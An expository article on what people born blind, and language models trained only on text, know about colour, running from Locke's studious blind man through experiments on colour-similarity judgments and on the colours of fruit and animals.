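# Colour knowledge in people born blind and in language models trained on text

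## Locke's question about colour and the blind

People born blind learn about colour almost entirely from what others say and write. Language models trained only on text are computer programs that learn to predict the next word of a passage, and they learn about colour only from writing. Researchers study both groups to find out how much knowledge of colour depends on seeing and how much can be learned from words. This is an old question in philosophy, and its best-known form comes from the English philosopher John Locke. His *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690) describes a "studious blind man" who had puzzled over the names of colours with the help of books and friends. One day the man bragged that he now understood what "scarlet" meant, and when a friend asked him what it was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

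Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, attribute a second example to Locke, in which a blind person learns that marigolds are yellow but thinks "yellow" refers to the flower's texture. This seems to be a loose paraphrase. Locke uses the word "marigold" only twice in the *Essay*, where he asks whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and his question is about sighted people. The example is still useful because it shows how a speaker can say something true while being wrong about what kind of property the sentence ascribes. Blind people do not seem to make this mistake. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which young blind children already understood that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive them.

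### What Locke claimed

Locke gives the argument behind the trumpet story in Book III, chapter iv, of the *Essay*. He held that a word means the idea it stands for in the mind of the person who uses it. Some ideas are complex, made up of other ideas. Others, such as red or the taste of pineapple, are simple and have no parts. A definition conveys a word's idea through several other words, each with an idea of its own. This works only for complex ideas, because the other words have to name the idea's parts. Locke added that words are only sounds, and a sound calls up the idea of red only in someone who already has that idea and has learned to connect the two. So a person who has not received a simple idea "by the proper inlet", which for colour is the eye, can "never come to know the signification of that word by any other words".

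Locke thought a blind man could learn from words what a statue is, because touch has given him the idea of shape, but not what a picture is. A sighted man who has never seen a rainbow can learn the word from an account of its shape, its size and the order of its colours, but a blind man cannot. One theory in Locke's day held that light consisted of tiny globules striking the back of the eye. Locke argued that a blind man could understand this theory perfectly and still have no idea of light, just as knowing the shape and motion of a knife gives nobody the idea of pain. Comparison can bring someone a little closer to an unfamiliar sensation. A person who hears that pineapple resembles certain fruits he has eaten can get nearer to its taste in his mind, but his idea will still be "very different from the true taste".

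Few people would dispute that no description will give a person born blind the idea that sighted people get by looking at something red. The further claim that such a person does not know what "red" means follows only if the meaning of "red" is an idea in the speaker's own mind, as Locke held. A reader who rejects Locke's theory of meaning can therefore accept the first claim without the second.

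Locke had little evidence for his claims about blind people. In Book I he mentions talking with a blind man who had no more notion of colours than someone born blind. Elsewhere he treats it as obvious that a blind man cannot sort things by colour or tell which flower has a given colour. Psychologists can test these predictions about what blind people know.

The argument also has a gap that later writers have used. A simple idea has no parts, but we can still describe how it relates to other ideas, for example by saying that orange lies between red and yellow. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made much the same point in a passage that Spence and Di Stefano (2026) quote at length in *Aligning sensations*. Nagel thought comparisons like the one with the trumpet were "of little use" for explaining sight to a person born blind. He suggested that structural features of perception "might be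 more accessible to objective description, even though something would ...".

The blind man's comparison of scarlet to the sound of a trumpet matches one that sighted people make. Spence and Di Stefano show that sighted writers and painters have paired the two for centuries, and they describe an experiment in which 31 participants without synaesthesia (the condition in which, for instance, sounds make a person see colours) matched the trumpet's sound most strongly with red. The reason isn't fully known, but it may be that red and a trumpet blast are both arousing, or that trumpets were once associated with soldiers in scarlet dress uniform. The studious blind man may have learned from his books and friends what sighted people associate with scarlet.

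### Four things that "knowing colour" can mean

Locke's story runs together several kinds of knowledge that the experiments keep apart.

Orange is nearer to red than to green, and pink is a pale red. The whole pattern of which colours count as closer and which as further apart is called the similarity structure of colour. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023), a joint review by researchers on abstract concepts, reports that people born blind know a good deal of this structure and that their judgments largely match those of sighted people.

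Knowledge about the colours of things, such as that ripe bananas are yellow, can be shallow or deep. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), describes a common intuition that she traces to Locke. It holds that a blind person could memorise "marigolds are yellow" as an arbitrary fact but would still lack any deeper understanding of colour. Deeper understanding would include knowing why two bananas are likely to have the same colour.

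Recognition is the ability to pick out instances of a property when one meets them. Banks and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a person blind from birth trying to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. The person may know that navy goes with grey but cannot use this knowledge until somebody says what colour each garment is. Recognition can lag behind other knowledge even after a person gains sight. William Molyneux asked in 1688 whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch could name them by looking after gaining sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, a review that takes up Molyneux's problem, describes five children between 8 and 17 who gained sight through treatment. They could tell objects apart by eye but could not connect what they saw with objects they already knew. The tests used objects rather than colours.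 A newly sighted person would start at a greater disadvantage with colours, since no one can learn what red is like by touch.

Finally, a person can know what it is like to see red. Tasting pineapple gives a person this kind of knowledge of its flavour, but reading a description does not. Readers often take Locke's "simple idea" to mean this kind of knowledge, which is a little anachronistic because the modern debate about the felt character of experience grew out of twentieth-century philosophy of mind.

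A person can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A sighted toddler can see red and match two red blocks while knowing very little about which things are red or why. A colour scientist born blind would know a great deal about which things are red and why, but could not see red or match the blocks by colour. Interviews and sorting tasks can measure knowledge of relations and of facts. Testing recognition requires a stimulus, and none of these tasks can measure knowledge of what seeing red is like.

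### The colour circle and CIELAB

Judging whether someone has the similarity structure right requires a description of it. The simplest is the colour circle, which places each hue beside the hues it most resembles. Goethe drew one in 1809, which *The well-tempered color circle* describes as having six steps: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, and back to red. The hues form a ring because of how they look, not because of the physics of light. Red light has the longest visible wavelengths and violet light the shortest, yet purple looks closer to red than green does, so a person who knew only the order of the wavelengths would misjudge which hues look alike.

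The circle covers hue alone, and a brick and a pink rose differ in other ways too. CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976, gives every colour three coordinates. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The coordinate a\* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b\* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The difference between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

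ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²)

In the CIELAB colour space, the full red of a standard computer screen is about 61 units from the web colour orange and about 171 from full green. These distances approximate the differences people see, but less well for large differences than for small ones, so CIELAB is only a convenient yardstick for a person's colour judgments.

### Turning judgments into maps and comparing them

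Suppose three people rate how different four colours are, with larger numbers for greater difference. The figures are invented.

| Pair | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| green and blue | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| orange and green | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| red and blue | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| red and green | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| orange and blue | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Multidimensional scaling turns such a list into a map on which similar items lie close together. If each unit in person A's list is drawn as a centimetre, red can go anywhere on a sheet of paper, with orange 3 cm to its right. Green must be 4 cm from orange and 5 cm from red. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle, so green can go directly above orange. Blue must be 4 cm from red, 3 cm from green and 5 cm from orange, which puts it directly above red. The four colours form a rectangle, and their order around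 its edge is red, orange, green, blue, as on a colour circle. These distances would not fit on a single line, because if red and orange are 3 apart and orange and green are 4 apart, red and green must be either 7 apart or 1, not 5.

Real judgments never fit a flat map exactly, so a computer moves the points until the distances on the map match the distances in the data as closely as it can get them. Because the method uses only distances, the finished map fits just as well if it is rotated or flipped.

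Representational similarity analysis compares the tables directly, without a map. It computes the correlation between the six numbers in A and the six in B, which is 1 when the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when there is no such relation. A and B correlate at about 0.95 even though B's numbers are bigger, because mostly the same pairs are close or far in both. C, which puts red as near to green as green is to blue, has a correlation of 0 with A. The same calculation can compare a blind group with a sighted group, or a language model with either.

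The animal study by Kim and colleagues comes close to this procedure. Twenty people born blind and twenty sighted people sorted cards bearing the names of 30 animals into piles, by colour in one round and by shape or skin texture in others. The researchers scored each pair of animals 1 if a participant had put both in the same pile and 0 if not. They averaged the scores within each group and calculated the rank correlation between the two groups' tables of averages. To test whether a correlation was larger than expected by chance, they scrambled the rows and columns of one table a thousand times and recalculated the correlation each time.

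Two groups' averages can agree closely even when many individuals differ. For skin texture, the blind group's table correlated with the sighted group's at 0.77. When the researchers compared each participant with the sighted group's table, the correlations averaged 0.44 for blind participants and 0.74 for sighted ones. So the blind group as a whole had a picture of animal skin much like the sighted group's, but many blind individuals did not.

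### What a text-trained model receives

A text-trained language model receives no light, sound or touch. Software splits its training text into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each with an identification number. The number for "red" is no more related to the number for "orange" than to the number for "Tuesday". For each piece, the model also has a word embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists, and researchers can measure the distances between the lists to fill in a table like the one above.

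The training text contains a lot of information about colour. It includes novels, paint catalogues, optics textbooks and even printed CIELAB coordinates, and sighted people wrote nearly all of it. Many current commercial models are also trained on images, so evidence about them does not show what can be learned from text alone.

People born blind lack sight, as text-trained models do, but they have other senses, a body and people to talk to, which the models lack. (Some studies call their participants early blind and include people who lost their sight by the age of six months. Strictly, congenitally blind people have had at most minimal light perception from birth.) Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, list sensing, talking with others and thinking as ways in which people learn. A blind child can feel the sun on a dark coat,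 ask why the coat is hot, and be corrected when she gets the answer wrong. Bodily experience also affects what blind adults know. In the experiment in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people acted out words silently. Both might mime peeling for "banana", and the blind participants' knowledge differed from that of the sighted mainly in details that reflected their own sensory and motor experience. Blind people's success at a colour task therefore doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

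### Having the concept of a colour

Would a blind person or a model that did well on every question about colour relations and facts have the concept of red? That depends on what having the concept requires, beyond producing the word. Philosophers call such a requirement a possession condition, and it can be something a thinker must be able to do or must have undergone. For red, it might be only a willingness to draw the right inferences, such as that whatever is scarlet is red. It might instead be the ability to recognise red, or the experience of seeing it, which Locke in effect required.

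A speaker can mean something by a word without meeting such a strict condition. A customer who cannot tell bronze from brass still means bronze when she orders a bronze hinge, because she uses the word as the foundry does, and the foundry can tell the two metals apart. Using a word with the meaning that better-placed speakers give it is called deference. A blind person who says "red" could be deferring to the sighted in the same way. Locke's view rules this out because it requires the meaning of a speaker's word to be an idea in that speaker's mind.

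Colour raises a special difficulty, because seeing seems to belong to what colour is. Locke himself thought so. In a passage that the Bodleian Libraries' *Primary and Secondary Qualities* reprints, he called colours nothing in the objects themselves but "powers to produce various sensations in us". Philosophers now call a concept response-dependent if explaining it requires mentioning the response that its instances produce in suitable subjects under suitable conditions. The standard formula for red is:

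A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

The word "normal" appears twice because a thing can look a different colour from the one it is for two reasons, and *Locke and the Meaning of Colour Words* (2010) gives an example of each. A white surface looks pink under a red bulb but is still white, so the conditions have to be normal. People with jaundice allegedly say that white things look yellowish to them, but those things are not yellow, so the observers have to be normal too.

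People born blind can understand how the formula works and explain why each "normal" is in it. If a sighted friend tells them how things look, they can even use it to sort laundry correctly by colour. But the formula explains red in terms of things looking red, and nothing has ever looked red to them.

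## How people born blind rank the similarity of colours

Ostarek and Bottini argue in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021) that colour words are a better test of what experience contributes to concepts than most other visual words, because only sight detects colour. A blind person could partly understand "glimmer" through touch, since things that glimmer are usually smooth, but touch doesn't help with "orange".

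In an experiment that Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper described at a conference in 1975, six adults blind from birth and 14 adults with normal sight judged how similar the colours were in every pair of nine colour names: red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet. Multidimensional scaling of the sighted group's judgments placed the names around a circle in the order of the spectrum. The blind group's judgments produced only two clusters, one of warm colours (red, orange, gold and yellow) and one of cool colours (the other five). The blind participants also differed a great deal from one another. Shepard and Cooper suggested that language contains plenty of information about how colours are related, but that people who have never seen colour fail to absorb most of it.

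Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, started from this result and asked whether people who go blind later in life judge colours like people born blind or like sighted people. The people born blind did surprisingly well.

### Marmor's experiment

Marmor tested 48 students from colleges in and around New York City, 16 in each of three groups. The early-blind group had been diagnosed as totally blind by the age of six months. The late-blind group had lost their sight between the ages of 6 and 30, at about 15 on average. The third group could see. Each group's average verbal IQ was between 113 and 115.

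Each student received 36 cards, each with a pair of colour names in print or braille. The cards showed no colours, so the sighted students also had to work from the names. Marmor told the students to treat two colours as similar if they blend into each other. For example, white blends through grey into black, so white is more similar to grey than to black. The students practised by scoring every pair from 1 to 9. Then they picked out the seven or eight most similar pairs and the seven or eight least similar, and sorted the rest into three piles in between. Finally, they ordered the cards within each pile and stacked the piles to rank all 36 pairs.

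Marmor analysed the rankings with INDSCAL, a scaling program that draws one map for a whole group and calculates how well it fits each member's answers. All three maps showed the nine names in a circle. The early-blind group's circle differed from the others only in swapping two pairs of neighbours, gold with yellow and purple with violet. These differences are small and may not be mistakes. The dictionary Marmor quotes uses the same phrase to place purple and violet midway between red and blue, so a student who relied on definitions could not have worked out which belongs next to blue.

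Such a program can produce a different map from a different starting layout, so Marmor ran it again from new random layouts, and ran the early-blind group's rankings a third time from the positions that Shepard and Cooper had reported. Every run produced the same pattern. Another program, which uses only the order of the similarities, not their size, also produced a circle for every group.

### How well the circle fits each person

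The three circles look alike, but some fit the students' answers much better than others. Marmor measured fit as the share of variance that a map explains, which is the square of the correlation between the distances on the map and the distances that the rankings imply. A perfect map would score 100%.

| | Sighted | Late blind | Early blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by a single line | 55% | 48% | 27% |
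| Variance explained by a flat map | 79% | 72% | 44% |
| Variance explained by four dimensions | 83% | 79% | 58% |
| Students for whom the group's flat map explains over 50% | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Students for whom it explains over 33% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Highest and lowest individual fit | 87% and 66% | 79% and 38% | 83% and 8% |
| Correlation between verbal IQ and fit | .76 | .46 | .65 |

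(Marmor's article prints "10 of 17" for the early-blind students above 33%, but the group had 16 members and her figure of 63% matches 10 of 16.)

Each student is scored against the map of their own group, so the scores measure how far the members of a group agree. The early-blind student who scored 83% fitted the group's circle about as closely as the best sighted student fitted the sighted one. The circle explained almost nothing about the answers of the student who scored 8%. Going from two dimensions to four improved the fit by four points for the sighted group and fourteen for the early-blind group. Marmor thought the gain from extra dimensions was negligible for every group, which is true of the sighted but not of the early-blind. Extra dimensions always improve the fit a little, even when they only capture noise, so the early-blind group's larger gain may only mean that their answers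 were noisier.

Averaging can also make a group look more knowledgeable than its members are. Suppose one person knows how the warm colours are related and guesses about the rest, while another knows only the cool ones. Their averaged rankings might form a decent colour circle even if neither person's rankings would alone. Marmor rejected this explanation because at least seven of the early-blind students fitted the circle well individually. Her argument is convincing for those seven, but it doesn't show what the six students below 33% knew.

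The link with IQ was also strong among the sighted students, which suggests that ranking 36 pairs consistently is hard even for people who can see colours. Some of the early-blind students' low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task. IQ cannot explain the gap between the groups, because their averages were almost identical. But people with an average verbal IQ of 114 are probably better than most at picking up facts from conversation and books, so the blind population as a whole might do worse than Marmor's students did.

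Marmor asked the students afterwards whether they had used the rainbow, the colour wheel or something similar. Five early-blind students said they had, ten said they had not, and one gave an unclear answer. She found no sign that the judgements of students who reported such a strategy fitted their group's map better, and the early-blind students who said they had not used one produced just as good a circle. Knowing only the order of the rainbow would not explain the circle, because that order puts red and violet at opposite ends. Judgements based on it alone would fit a line about as well as a circle, but the early-blind group's judgements fitted a line much worse.

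When Marmor asked the early-blind students how they had learned about colours, few mentioned school, except for some who had learned about the spectrum in science lessons. Most described chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for a sighted public. Marmor added other sources. Her dictionary describes yellow as "somewhat less red than orange", which relates three colours in one phrase. A listener could also infer from grammar that blue is next to green and not next to yellow, because people talk about a bluish green but not a bluish yellow.

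### Judging names and judging samples

Shepard and Cooper (1992) published their experiment seventeen years after the talk, in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*. They reported that all of their totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some fell within the range of people with colour-blindness.

When the colour-blind participants ranked the nine colour names by similarity, scaling gave the usual circle. When they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green, because those colours look much alike to them. People with normal colour vision produced the same circle both times.

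In *How the Blind "See" Colour*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Auckland, Saysani (2017) found the same split between seen and named colours in people with severe red-green colour-blindness. When they judged coloured cards, their map collapsed along the red-green dimension, as expected. When they only heard the colour names, their map did not differ significantly from that of people with normal colour vision. Saysani also printed the colour names on the same cards, and the map immediately spread out along the red-green dimension.

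A colour-blind person evidently knows that red and green are very different without seeing them that way. Sayim, Jameson and colleagues (2005), in *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color*, take this as evidence that people have two representations of colour, one that comes from their language and is much the same for all its speakers, and one that comes from their own eyes. Shepard and Cooper had argued instead that a single representation serves both names and appearances. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, compared people's similarity judgments of 93 colours. Without using any labels, they could align the structures of these judgments across people with typical colour vision, but could not align them with those of colour-blind people. This fits the idea that judgments of actual colours reveal differences that judgments of names can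 hide.

Sighted participants who rank colour names may rely partly on what they have heard about colours, as colour-blind participants must when they put "red" and "green" far apart. So if blind participants rank the names in a similar way, they may be matching knowledge that sighted participants also got partly from language.

Shepard and Cooper also tested one person with rod monochromacy, who could see light and dark but no hues. This person's similarity ranking of the colour names roughly matched those of people with normal colour vision. The result counts against the suggestion that a person must have seen some hues to learn how they are related, though it is only one case, and this person could see objects and watch how other people handled them.

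### Why the studies disagree

Marmor offered two explanations for why her results conflicted with Shepard and Cooper's. Their participants may have differed in age from hers, which would matter if blind people keep learning about colours for many years. Shepard and Cooper had also tested only six blind people, which may have been too few to show the range of knowledge she found.

Chance might well explain why none of Shepard and Cooper's six blind participants fell within the sighted range. If Marmor's figure of 7 in 16 is the true share of people born blind who fit the circle reasonably well, six people chosen at random would include none of them only about 3% of the time. But falling within the sighted range is harder than passing Marmor's 50% mark, since her worst sighted student reached 66%. If only 2 in 16 blind people do that well, a group of six would include none of them about 45%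 of the time. A small group also gives a less reliable average map, because one or two people with odd rankings can distort it.

Later studies with more participants or different words have not settled the question. Saysani's thesis also tested people born blind and people who had lost their sight later, and both groups produced flat maps close to the colour circle. When a further test replaced the basic colour terms with more descriptive ones, both groups again grouped them appropriately. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), which compares the colour words of language models with perceptual colour space, cites a 2018 article by Saysani and colleagues as evidence of a "striking understanding" of colour similarity in people born blind.

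Shin, Ohmi and Lee (2015), in *The Space of Color terms in the Congenitally Blind*, asked fifteen blind people in Japan to judge the similarity of all pairs of 16 Japanese colour names. The judgments grouped the colours into dark, light, warm and cool, but showed no colour circle or other order of hues. An earlier report in Korean, Shin and Ohmi (2012), *Characteristics of Color Terms and Their Interrelationship in Congenitally Blind People*, seems to describe the same survey in more detail. In the similarity ratings, white was far from every other colour, brown, grey, navy and black formed a group, and the remaining colours were mixed together. The participants were between their twenties and their sixties. Some had lost their sight as late as the age of four, although the researchers checked that none had any visual experience of colour.

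The choice of words probably explains part of the difference. Marmor's nine names were all names of hues, so the students had little else to sort them by. The Japanese list included white, black, grey, brown and navy, which differ from the other colours largely in being lighter, darker or duller. Even sighted people's ratings of that list would not form a simple circle, because white, grey and black have no place on a hue circle. Blind people who know that navy is dark and pink is light could reasonably sort the names by lightness first. But this does not explain why red, green and blue ended up mixed together in the ratings, since sighted people would keep them well apart. On that point, the Japanese study did not find the structure that Marmor found.

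Marmor's students were also given a definition of similarity. People learn about blending from talk of paint and dye, and a blind person might know that red and yellow make orange without having thought about whether orange looks like red. People with the same knowledge could give poorer answers if they were only asked to judge how similar two colours are.

### Whether purple can be redder than blue

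Marmor asked blind people to compare colours directly, whereas Bedny and Kim (2020), in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, tested whether blind people use their knowledge of colour similarity when they judge ordinary sentences. Colour words come in degrees, so it makes sense to say that one red apple is redder than another. But it sounds odd to say that a red apple is redder than a blue plate, even though this is arguably true.

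Twenty blind and fifteen sighted adults rated how natural it sounded to compare two objects' colours with words such as "redder". The objects had the same colour (two red mugs), similar colours (a red mug and a purple one) or very different colours (a red mug and a blue one). Both groups found "redder" most natural for two red objects, less natural for red and purple, and least natural for red and blue. The sighted group's ratings differed more between similar and very different colours than the blind group's did.

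The middle rating for purple shows that the blind adults as a group knew more than which colours are warm and which are cool. In Shepard and Cooper's experiment, the blind group's judgments put purple and blue together among the cool colours, well away from red. Someone who knew only about warm and cool colours would find "redder" equally strange for purple and blue. Having heard that purple is a mixture of red and blue would be enough to produce the middle rating. The weaker effect in the blind group could mean that every blind participant made a slightly weaker distinction, or that some made it as sharply as the sighted and others hardly at all. Marmor's results make the second possibility plausible.

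### Groups and individuals

Blind people also differ widely from one another in their judgments about animals. Kim and colleagues found this when people sorted animals by skin texture, and *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports it for judgments of how similar animals are. Among sighted participants, one person's judgments about birds correlated with the others' at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.19 among blind participants. For mammals, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.38.

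One likely reason is that sighted people all learn from much the same evidence. Anyone with normal colour vision can see that orange is close to red without being told. A blind person's knowledge depends on the conversations they happen to have, the books available to them and how curious they are. The students who told Marmor about rubies and sunsets were describing this kind of patchy education. It would leave some people knowing the whole colour circle, others only a rough division into warm and cool, and a few very little. It would also explain why the averaged rankings of many blind people can closely resemble the sighted pattern, since the gaps in their knowledge differ and partly cancel out.

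The evidence that blind and sighted people understand the relations between colours in the same way is strong for groups of educated adults judging the names of hues, but much weaker for other groups and other lists of words. Individual blind people often lack this shared understanding. In Marmor's experiment, fewer than half of the early-blind students passed a test that every sighted student passed. Those who passed show that people can know how colours are related without sight, and a few clear successes are better evidence of this than the group average.

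Marmor did not think that these students knew everything about the meaning of colour words. She used a list by the psychologists George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird of five things that a word's meaning does. A meaning relates the word to other words, gives access to stored knowledge, limits how the word can appear in a sentence, indicates what the thing it names is for, and settles which things the word applies to. Marmor saw little reason to expect blind people to have trouble with anything except the last. She expected that a blind student who suddenly gained sight would be unable to point to the red things in a room, though she had no way to test this. Sighted children can tell colours apart in infancy but are surprisingly slow to learn to name them. Marmor suggested that they too may first learn how the colour words are related to one another, and only later attach the words firmly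 to the colours they see.

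## What people born blind know about the colours of animals and fruit

A person can know that orange is close to red without knowing what colour a carrot is. A sighted child can learn this by looking at one, but a blind child has to be told or work it out. Experiments suggest that most adults born blind know the colours of common fruit and vegetables but know much less about the colours of animals.

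### Fruit and vegetables

Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007), in *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts*, asked blind and sighted adults to pick the odd one out from sets of three items. *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, in The American Scholar, gives the example of a banana, a pineapple and a lime. The lime is the green one, but it is also the smallest and the sourest, so someone who picks it may have a reason other than colour. From many answers, the researchers could work out how similar people found each pair of items and check whether they judged items of the same colour to be more similar.

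In an experiment by Connolly and colleagues, colour affected how sighted people judged the similarity of fruit and vegetables, but not how blind people did. Ignorance of the colours cannot explain this difference. Most of the blind participants named the colours accurately, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025). When Connolly and colleagues looked only at the blind participants who knew the colours well, colour still made no difference to their choices. The two groups' judgments were otherwise similar, with a correlation above 0.88 according to Kim and colleagues.

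Connolly and colleagues suggested that blind people's knowledge of these colours is "merely stipulated". On this view, a blind woman who has been told that lemons are yellow can repeat the fact, but it plays no part in how she thinks about lemons. This is close to the intuition that Bedny traces to Locke.

The experiment supports this reading only weakly, because neither group's choices depended on colour when the items were household ones. Sighted people understand colour and know what colour their towels and kettles are, but they ignored it, presumably because towels and kettles come in any colour. So people can understand a fact and still leave it out when they judge similarity. Sighted people do use colour with fruit, to tell a lemon from a lime or a ripe banana from an unripe one. A blind shopper does this by touch and smell, so colour is of little use to her however well she understands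 it.

Ratings that Speed and colleagues collected from 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers fit this explanation. The participants rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each of 100 things through each of the senses. The blind group's average for vision was 4.09 and the sighted group's was 4.36, a difference small enough to be chance. For touch, the blind group's average was clearly higher, at 3.35 against 2.74. Blind people evidently know that fruit is something people see, but touch matters more to them. (Some of the blind participants had lost their sight as late as the age of five, so a few may have remembered seeing.)

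A fairer test of whether this knowledge is merely stipulated would ask questions that depend on colour. In a study by Bedny and Kim, blind adults used what they knew about colour when judging comparisons with "redder". Some colour facts do have to be stipulated. Most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, and Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that blind people can only have learned this as a stated fact. But sighted people could not have worked it out either. They know it from seeing the buses, which does not explain why the buses are yellow.

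The odd-one-out task shows that colour matters less in blind people's thinking about fruit than in sighted people's. Sighted people may give appearance extra weight for other living things too. In the experiments in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, sighted participants seemed to rely partly on appearance when they judged how similar birds are.

### Sorting animals by colour

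With animals, many blind people lack the colour facts themselves. The 20 blind and 20 sighted adults who sorted 30 animals into piles for Kim and colleagues were about 30 years old on average and had about 15 years of education. They sorted the animals by the outline of the body, then by the texture of the skin, and then by "color or pattern". (A second sighted group of 35 people, whom the researchers recruited online, did not sort these animals. They set a standard for other tasks, in which people ordered animals by size or height or picked the one with the oddest shape.)

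The table gives the correlations for each kind of sorting. Its last row scores how easily sighted people put each feature into words.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group's average with sighted group's average | .81 | .77 | .35 |
| Each sighted person with the other sighted people | .60 | .74 | .53 |
| Each blind person with the sighted group | .46 | .44 | .12 |
| Each blind person with the other blind people | .46 | .51 | .18 |
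| Sighted group with evolutionary relatedness | .45 | .48 | .03 |
| Blind group with evolutionary relatedness | .50 | .56 | .21 |
| Ease of putting into words (0 to 1) | .11 | .17 | .47 |

The blind participants agreed with the sighted group about shape almost as well as sighted people agreed with one another, and the difference was not statistically significant, but they hardly agreed with the sighted group about colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people consistently put the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, the pig with the flamingo, and the killer whale with the panda, the skunk and the zebra. None of these groups appeared in the blind participants' averaged piles. More than 30% of the blind participants gave answers about shape, texture, size or height that were indistinguishable from sighted people's, but none gave such answers about colour.

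The blind participants also disagreed with one another about colour, so they did not share an alternative picture of what animals look like. They had no trouble with sorting itself. When the blind and sighted participants sorted the same animals by habitat, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.83. Blind participants did rate animals as less familiar than sighted participants did (2.58 against 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 4), but unfamiliarity with animals in general would not explain why the groups differed so much more on colour than on shape.

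### Remembering what sighted people say

A blind person could learn what animals look like by remembering sighted people's descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". Kim and colleagues reasoned that if blind people learn mainly this way, they should agree with sighted people most about the features that are easiest to describe and least about those that are hardest.

They measured ease of description by asking the sighted participants to label each of their piles. For each animal, they then counted how often people had used each word and calculated Simpson's diversity index:

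D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here nᵢ is the number of times people used a particular word, N is the total number of words they gave, and D is the chance that two of those words drawn at random are the same. Suppose ten people each give one word for the polar bear's pile, eight of them "white" and two "pale". Then D is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64. D would be 1 if all ten had said "white" and 0 if all ten had used different words.

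Colour was the easiest feature to describe, scoring 0.47 against 0.17 for skin texture and 0.11 for shape. Sighted people labelled their colour piles in a word or two, and 90% of them used much the same labels. Their shape labels were long and varied, and often fit several piles, as "four legs" does. Yet blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour and agreed most about shape, which contradicts the description hypothesis that they should agree most about the features that are easiest to describe.

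This is strong evidence against the idea that blind people pick up whatever is easy to put into words. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they rely on remembered descriptions, because sighted people may seldom mention facts that are easy to state. Two people looking at a crow have no reason to tell each other that it is black. Kim and colleagues considered whether people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes and knew of no evidence that they do. Whether written text contains these colours is disputed. The findings on fruit suggest that the amount of talk does matter. Shoppers and cooks have to say whether they want red or green peppers, and most blind people know these colours. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green, which a family might well mention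 to a small child.

Locke would have explained the gap by touch, which teaches a blind person about shapes but not colours. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word with a memory of white, but a blind person can connect it only with other words. Kim and colleagues concede that their data do not fully rule out this explanation. But connecting words would have been enough for this task, because anyone who remembers hearing polar bears, sheep and swans called "white" can put the three cards in one pile without any idea of what white looks like. Locke could still say that links between words alone are harder to remember, but then he would have to explain why blind adults remember the colours of fruit.

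### Working it out from the kind of animal

Kim and colleagues proposed that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where and how it lives. For example, someone who has never heard a bat described can conclude that it is furry if she knows that bats are mammals and that mammals generally have fur. If she also knows that bats fly, she can conclude that a bat has wings and a body shaped roughly like a bird's. Consistent with this proposal, the blind participants tended to treat bats as like mammals in texture but like birds in shape.

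The best evidence that blind people infer what animals look like, rather than recalling descriptions, comes from their mistakes. When researchers asked whether various animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur, half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, 45% said so of rhinos and 30% of elephants. More than 95% of sighted participants said that these animals have skin. Somebody who had memorised descriptions of hippos would be unlikely to say that they have fur, but it is a sensible guess for somebody who knows only that hippos are mammals. The blind participants were no more likely than the sighted to say that a bird has fur. For sharks, 55% of the blind participants said scales, as one would expect of a fish, while 75% of the sighted said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants were right more often than the sighted.

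Blind people were also less sure of differences between animals of the same kind. As a group, they ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group reliably ranked bears as larger than cows. Knowing that two animals are both land mammals is not enough to tell their shapes apart. When sorting by shape, blind participants tended to put all the land mammals together, while sighted participants separated gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths from animals like deer and lions.

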